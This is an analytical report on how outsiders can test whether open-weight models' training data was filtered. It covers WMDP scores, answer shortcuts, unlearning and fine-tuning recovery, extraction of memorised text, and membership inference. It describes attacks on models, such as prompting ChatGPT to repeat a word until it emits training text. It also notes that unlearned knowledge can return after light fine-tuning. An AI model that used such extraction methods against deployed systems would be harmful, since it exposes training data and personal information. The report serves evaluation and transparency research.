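Competition is probably the most important reason for secrecy about data in general. Mistral calls its datasets proprietary, and the choice and mixture of training text strongly affect how good a model is. The developers of Olmo 3 and Apertus have less to lose from disclosure, because they are nonprofit and public institutions. IBM is a better test of whether competition requires secrecy, because it sells AI to businesses, yet it earned every point in the index for data, computing power and other resources. Wan and colleagues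 conclude that a company's own choices are a core factor in how much it discloses.

IBM's example has limits, because openness may attract business customers and Granite's data is less valuable to rivals than Gemini's would be. But Meta was competing directly with Google and Mistral when it published the Llama 3 pipeline in 2024. Competition might justify keeping the data mixture or the best quality filters secret. It is a much weaker excuse for withholding the share of abusive pages a filter missed, because that figure would hardly help a rival build a better model.

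## What tests of the released models reveal about filtering

Outsiders can download the models from Meta, Google and Mistral and test them with questions, even without access to the training data. A model that answers a virology question correctly must have learned the answer, or enough to work it out, during training. Its answers are therefore indirect evidence of what the filters let through.

### Scores on biology and chemistry tests

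The obvious first test is WMDP, which O'Brien and colleagues used to measure the effect of their filters. It has 1,273 questions on biology and 408 on chemistry, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | WMDP biology, % | WMDP chemistry, % | Virology test, % |
|---|---|---|---|
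| Muse Glimmer 30B | 86.5 | 75.2 | 37.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 85.9 | 80.5 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3.6 27B (Alibaba) | 84.8 | 74.8 | 33.7 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 89.1 | 84.2 | 48.0 |
| Muse Spark | 88.4 | 85.6 | 49.7 |
| Mistral Small 3 24B | 77.6 | – | – |

Meta ran all of these tests except Mistral's, including those on its rivals' models. It published the first four rows on Muse Glimmer's Hugging Face page and the fifth in its safety report on Muse Spark. Meta had an interest in the comparison, because it argued that Muse Glimmer adds little to what people can already download. But anyone with the hardware can repeat the WMDP tests on the open models, since the weights and questions are public.

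The Mistral Small 3 score dates from May 2025 and comes from AVID (2025), a public database of AI vulnerabilities. The model is more than a year older than Muse Glimmer, so its lower score isn't evidence that Mistral filtered more. The score is also weak evidence about Mistral Large 4, which has about 40 times as many parameters as Mistral Small 3.

Small gaps between scores in the table can be due to chance, which moves a score of around 86% by about one percentage point on a test of 1,273 questions and about two points on a test of 408. Scores also depend on how the tester puts the questions. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) says that the company's open-weight programming model seemed to do best on biology and chemistry with no system prompt. Meta also had to use a second model to extract some of the answers, because they weren't in the expected format.

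### Why a model can pass without hazardous knowledge

Many of WMDP's questions overlap with ordinary science. One, about what a certain enzyme does when influenza viruses copy themselves, is textbook virology. A student who had forgotten the answer could still rule out some options because they contradict basic facts about the virus.

Some of the biology questions can be answered from the answer options alone. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option gives a score of 46%. When they showed three language models only the options, the models scored between 50% and 55%. All three were right on 405 questions, or 32% of the total, compared with about 20 questions if they had been guessing independently.

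The cybersecurity part of WMDP has a similar problem. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), a paper on making models forget things, reports a manual check of 128 of the cybersecurity questions. The researchers judged that 20 of them didn't test dangerous knowledge. They calculated that a model that had lost all its dangerous knowledge but kept the rest would still score about 30% to 37%.

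### How filtered and unfiltered models score

Filtering biology content from the training data lowered these scores in the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained. Their unfiltered model answered 52.8% of the biology questions correctly, while the two main filtered models answered 39.9% and 41.2%. The filtered models still scored well above the 25% expected from guessing, probably because some questions can be answered using shortcuts or general science knowledge.

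The team therefore also used a harder version of the test. The model never sees the four options together. Instead, the researchers measure how probable it finds each answer on its own and count the most probable one as its choice. On this version, the model with the strongest filter fell to chance. The team ran the same tests on several released models:

| Model | All biology questions, % | Without the 405 guessable questions, % | Answers scored separately, % |
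|---|---|---|---|
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 34.7 | 24.4 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 33.9 | 26.8 |
| No filter | 52.8 | 43.2 | 36.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4 | 64.6 | 46.3 |

Google described "considerable safety filtering" for Gemma 3, yet its 4-billion-parameter model did about as well as O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model on the hardest version of the biology test. Llama 3.1 8B did much better. Google and Meta trained on far more text than O'Brien and colleagues, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that neither company removed most of the relevant biology.

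### What a high score counts against

Suppose a filter worked perfectly, and the model had to guess whenever a question depended on the removed material. If it could answer a share g of the questions in some other way, its expected score would be

g + 0.25(1 − g)

If g were 32%, the share of questions that the three models answered without seeing them, the score would be about 49%. g would have to be 82% for the score to reach Muse Glimmer's 86.5%. A strong model knows a lot of general biology, so g could be well above 32%, but 82% seems too high if the filter had removed most of the virology literature, as O'Brien and colleagues' filter did. The scores of Muse Glimmer, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 are therefore evidence that their training data did not go through a filter that was both broad and effective.

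These tests don't rule out a biology filter, because a filter that works well for a small training run can let many hazardous papers through in a large one. O'Brien and colleagues' word list caught about 98% of the hazardous papers in a test set. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 28 times as much text as O'Brien and colleagues used. If hazardous papers were equally common in both collections and Meta had used a filter this good, the 2% it missed would be more than half as many papers as O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model learned from.

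A narrow filter would barely change a model's WMDP score, even if it removed the most dangerous documents in the training data. If a developer removed a few hundred documents with detailed protocols for making a virus more dangerous, and the model no longer knew the answers to 20 WMDP questions as a result, it would still guess about five of them correctly. Its score would fall by 15 questions out of 1,273, or 1.2 percentage points, which is about the size of the random error.

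A model can get a high score despite a filter in two other ways. WMDP has been public since March 2024, so newer models may have learned from copies of the questions. Muse Glimmer could also have learned the answers from Muse Spark, its teacher model.

The virology scores are also inconclusive. Muse Glimmer scored 6.5 points below Gemma 4 on the Virology Capabilities Test, although the two were level on WMDP biology. Meta would get roughly this pattern by removing practical laboratory advice but leaving in general biology. However, small models tend to lose practical detail first, and Qwen3.6, which is about the same size, scored even lower. The test would also fail to detect the narrowest filters because, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it leaves out explicitly hazardous material.

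### What a low score could mean

If one of these models had scored 40% on WMDP biology, filtering could have been the cause, but so could a small model size or little scientific text in the training data. In Meta's tests for the Code World Model report, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 61.4% on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, nine points below Llama 4 Maverick. OpenAI says it filtered gpt-oss's training data for CBRN material, which doesn't include cybersecurity, so the filter probably doesn't explain the gap.

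Developers can also lower a model's WMDP score after pretraining by using "unlearning" methods, which alter the model so that it does badly on a chosen subject. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that one such method reduced WMDP scores while largely preserving other abilities, but warns that a lower score doesn't prove the hazardous abilities are gone.

An outsider with the weights can sometimes tell these cases apart by training the model a little more. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to dangerous biology. Biology scores quickly rose again in the model treated with circuit breaking, the post-training method they had used for comparison, but didn't change in the filtered models. So if a model scores badly on WMDP but recovers after training on unrelated articles, it already had the knowledge. If it doesn't recover,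 filtering is a more likely explanation, though a model that never had much biology in its data would behave the same way.

This is probably the most useful test outsiders can run, but it only helps with a model that scores badly to begin with, and none of the models in the first table does.

### Why toxicity tests are less informative

Prompting a model for insults reveals even less about its training data, because a model can learn insults from novels and news reports.

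O'Brien and colleagues tested two small safety-trained models from another team, one of which had been trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning, but much easier to manipulate with a prompt containing examples of harmful answers. In that second test, an outsider who assumed the better-behaved model had the cleaner data would have been wrong.

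O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for knowledge, which depends on a few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. The two models had only 1.7 billion parameters each, so larger models may behave differently.

### Extracting memorised text

Knowledge tests can suggest that a model learned about a subject, but they can't identify the documents it learned from. Extraction, or getting a model to reproduce memorised text, can sometimes identify those documents. Meta and Google could compare the output with their own training data, but outsiders need another way to check it.

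In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested whether models, including the first Llama and Mistral 7B, would reproduce text from their training data. They prompted each model with five-token snippets of Wikipedia and collected about a billion tokens of output. They then searched the output for runs of at least 50 tokens that also appeared in a nine-terabyte collection of public web text, much of which the developers had probably used too. Llama and Mistral 7B both reproduced such passages, but these made up less than 1% of their output.

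The same team found that ChatGPT rarely reproduced training text in normal use. When they asked it to repeat a single word forever, it eventually stopped doing so and produced memorised text about 150 times as often. An extraction test may therefore find nothing just because it used the wrong prompt.

Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) used a more sensitive method in *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models*. With access to the weights, they could calculate the probability that a model given 50 tokens from a book would produce the next 50, rather than wait for it to do so. For Llama 3.1 70B, the probability was at least 50% for passages covering about 42% of the first Harry Potter book. For the largest Llama 1 model, such passages covered only about 4% of it. The models had memorised very little of most other books.

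To have a 50% chance of producing a whole 50-token passage, a model has to give each token a probability of about 98.6% on average, since 0.986⁵⁰ is about 0.5. Even if a model that had never seen the passage gave each correct token a 50% probability, which is generous, it would produce all 50 only about once in a quadrillion tries. Except for very predictable text, such as a list of numbers in order, a match of this length is close to proof that the passage was in the training data.

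A model's ability to recite a passage doesn't prove which page the passage came from. If a model recited a paragraph from a pornographic site that Meta had blocked, the paragraph might have come from a forum where someone had pasted it. In that case, Meta's statement that it blocked the site would still be true, but its filters would have let the text through.

Failure to extract a document from a model is very weak evidence that the document was filtered out, because models memorise so little of their training data. Suppose a model can recite 1% of its training documents, and 100 hazardous papers got past the filter. A researcher who tried all 100 would have a 37% chance of extracting none (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). The model could still have learned a lot of science from papers it can't recite.

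Simpler tests need even more caution. AVID (2026) lists a test in which Mistral Small 3 had to fill gaps in passages from literature. It showed no sign of a leak in 143 of 256 attempts. The other 113 are weak evidence that Mistral trained on the books, because a model can learn a character's name from a review or a school essay. In another AVID entry, the same model showed no sign of a leak in any of 30 attempts to make it continue New York Times articles, but Mistral could still have trained on thousands of the newspaper's articles.

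### Membership inference

Membership inference means trying to tell whether a text was in the training data, even if the model can't reproduce it. A model usually predicts text it was trained on slightly better than similar text it wasn't, so the simplest method measures how confidently it predicts each word. But some text is easy to predict even without training on it, so a model may be more confident about a standard cookie notice that wasn't in its training data than about an odd poem that was.

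Researchers often score methods for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data by giving them pairs of texts, one from the data and one not, and counting how often they rank the first as more likely to have been included. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested several methods on models with public training data, so they knew the right answers. Most methods did barely better than guessing. The researchers point out that developers train on huge collections and show the model most texts only a few times, so each text leaves little trace.

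Some earlier results had looked much better. Duan and colleagues found that this could happen when the texts outside the training data were newer than those inside it. A method can then tell the two groups apart by their dates and references to recent events, without detecting whether the model trained on them.

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tried an approach that takes much more computation. They trained many extra models, some with a given text and some without it, to learn what difference the text makes. This worked better, but in realistic conditions the methods still ranked fewer than 70% of pairs correctly. An outsider also couldn't do this properly for Gemma or Llama without knowing roughly what else was in the training data.

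A method with that level of accuracy is of little use for finding a filter's mistakes. Suppose a filter missed 20 of 1,000 hazardous pages, and the method correctly flags 65% of those 20 but wrongly flags 35% of the other 980. It would flag 13 pages that were in the training data and 343 that weren't.

Combining weak results from thousands of pages on one site could show more clearly whether the site was in the training data. The researcher would need to compare them with similar pages known not to be in the training data. If those were newer pages from the same site, the test might pick up differences in date instead. Even convincing evidence that a site was missing wouldn't show that a filter had removed it, because the developer might never have collected it.

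### What each test could show

The table leaves out CSAM, for which outsiders have hardly any lawful way to test either the data or the models.

| Content | Test | What a positive result would show | What a negative result would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | Try to extract a known person's contact details in a long passage | The passage was in the training data, though perhaps from another page | Very little, because models memorise only a small share of their data |
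| Adult text | Try to extract passages from a site the developer says it blocked | The text got past the filters, from the site or from a copy elsewhere | Very little, for the same reason |
| Toxic text | Prompt the model for abuse | The model can write abuse, which it could have learned from ordinary text | The model may have learned to refuse in post-training |
| Weapons-related material | WMDP or a similar knowledge test | A broad, effective filter is unlikely, but a narrow one is possible | A filter is possible, but so are a small model, little scientific text or unlearning |
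| Weapons-related material | Fine-tune a low-scoring model on unrelated text and test it again | If the score recovers, the model already had the knowledge | If the score stays low, a filter is more likely but not certain |
| Any text | Membership inference | A weak hint that the text was in the data | A weak hint that it wasn't, with no indication of why |
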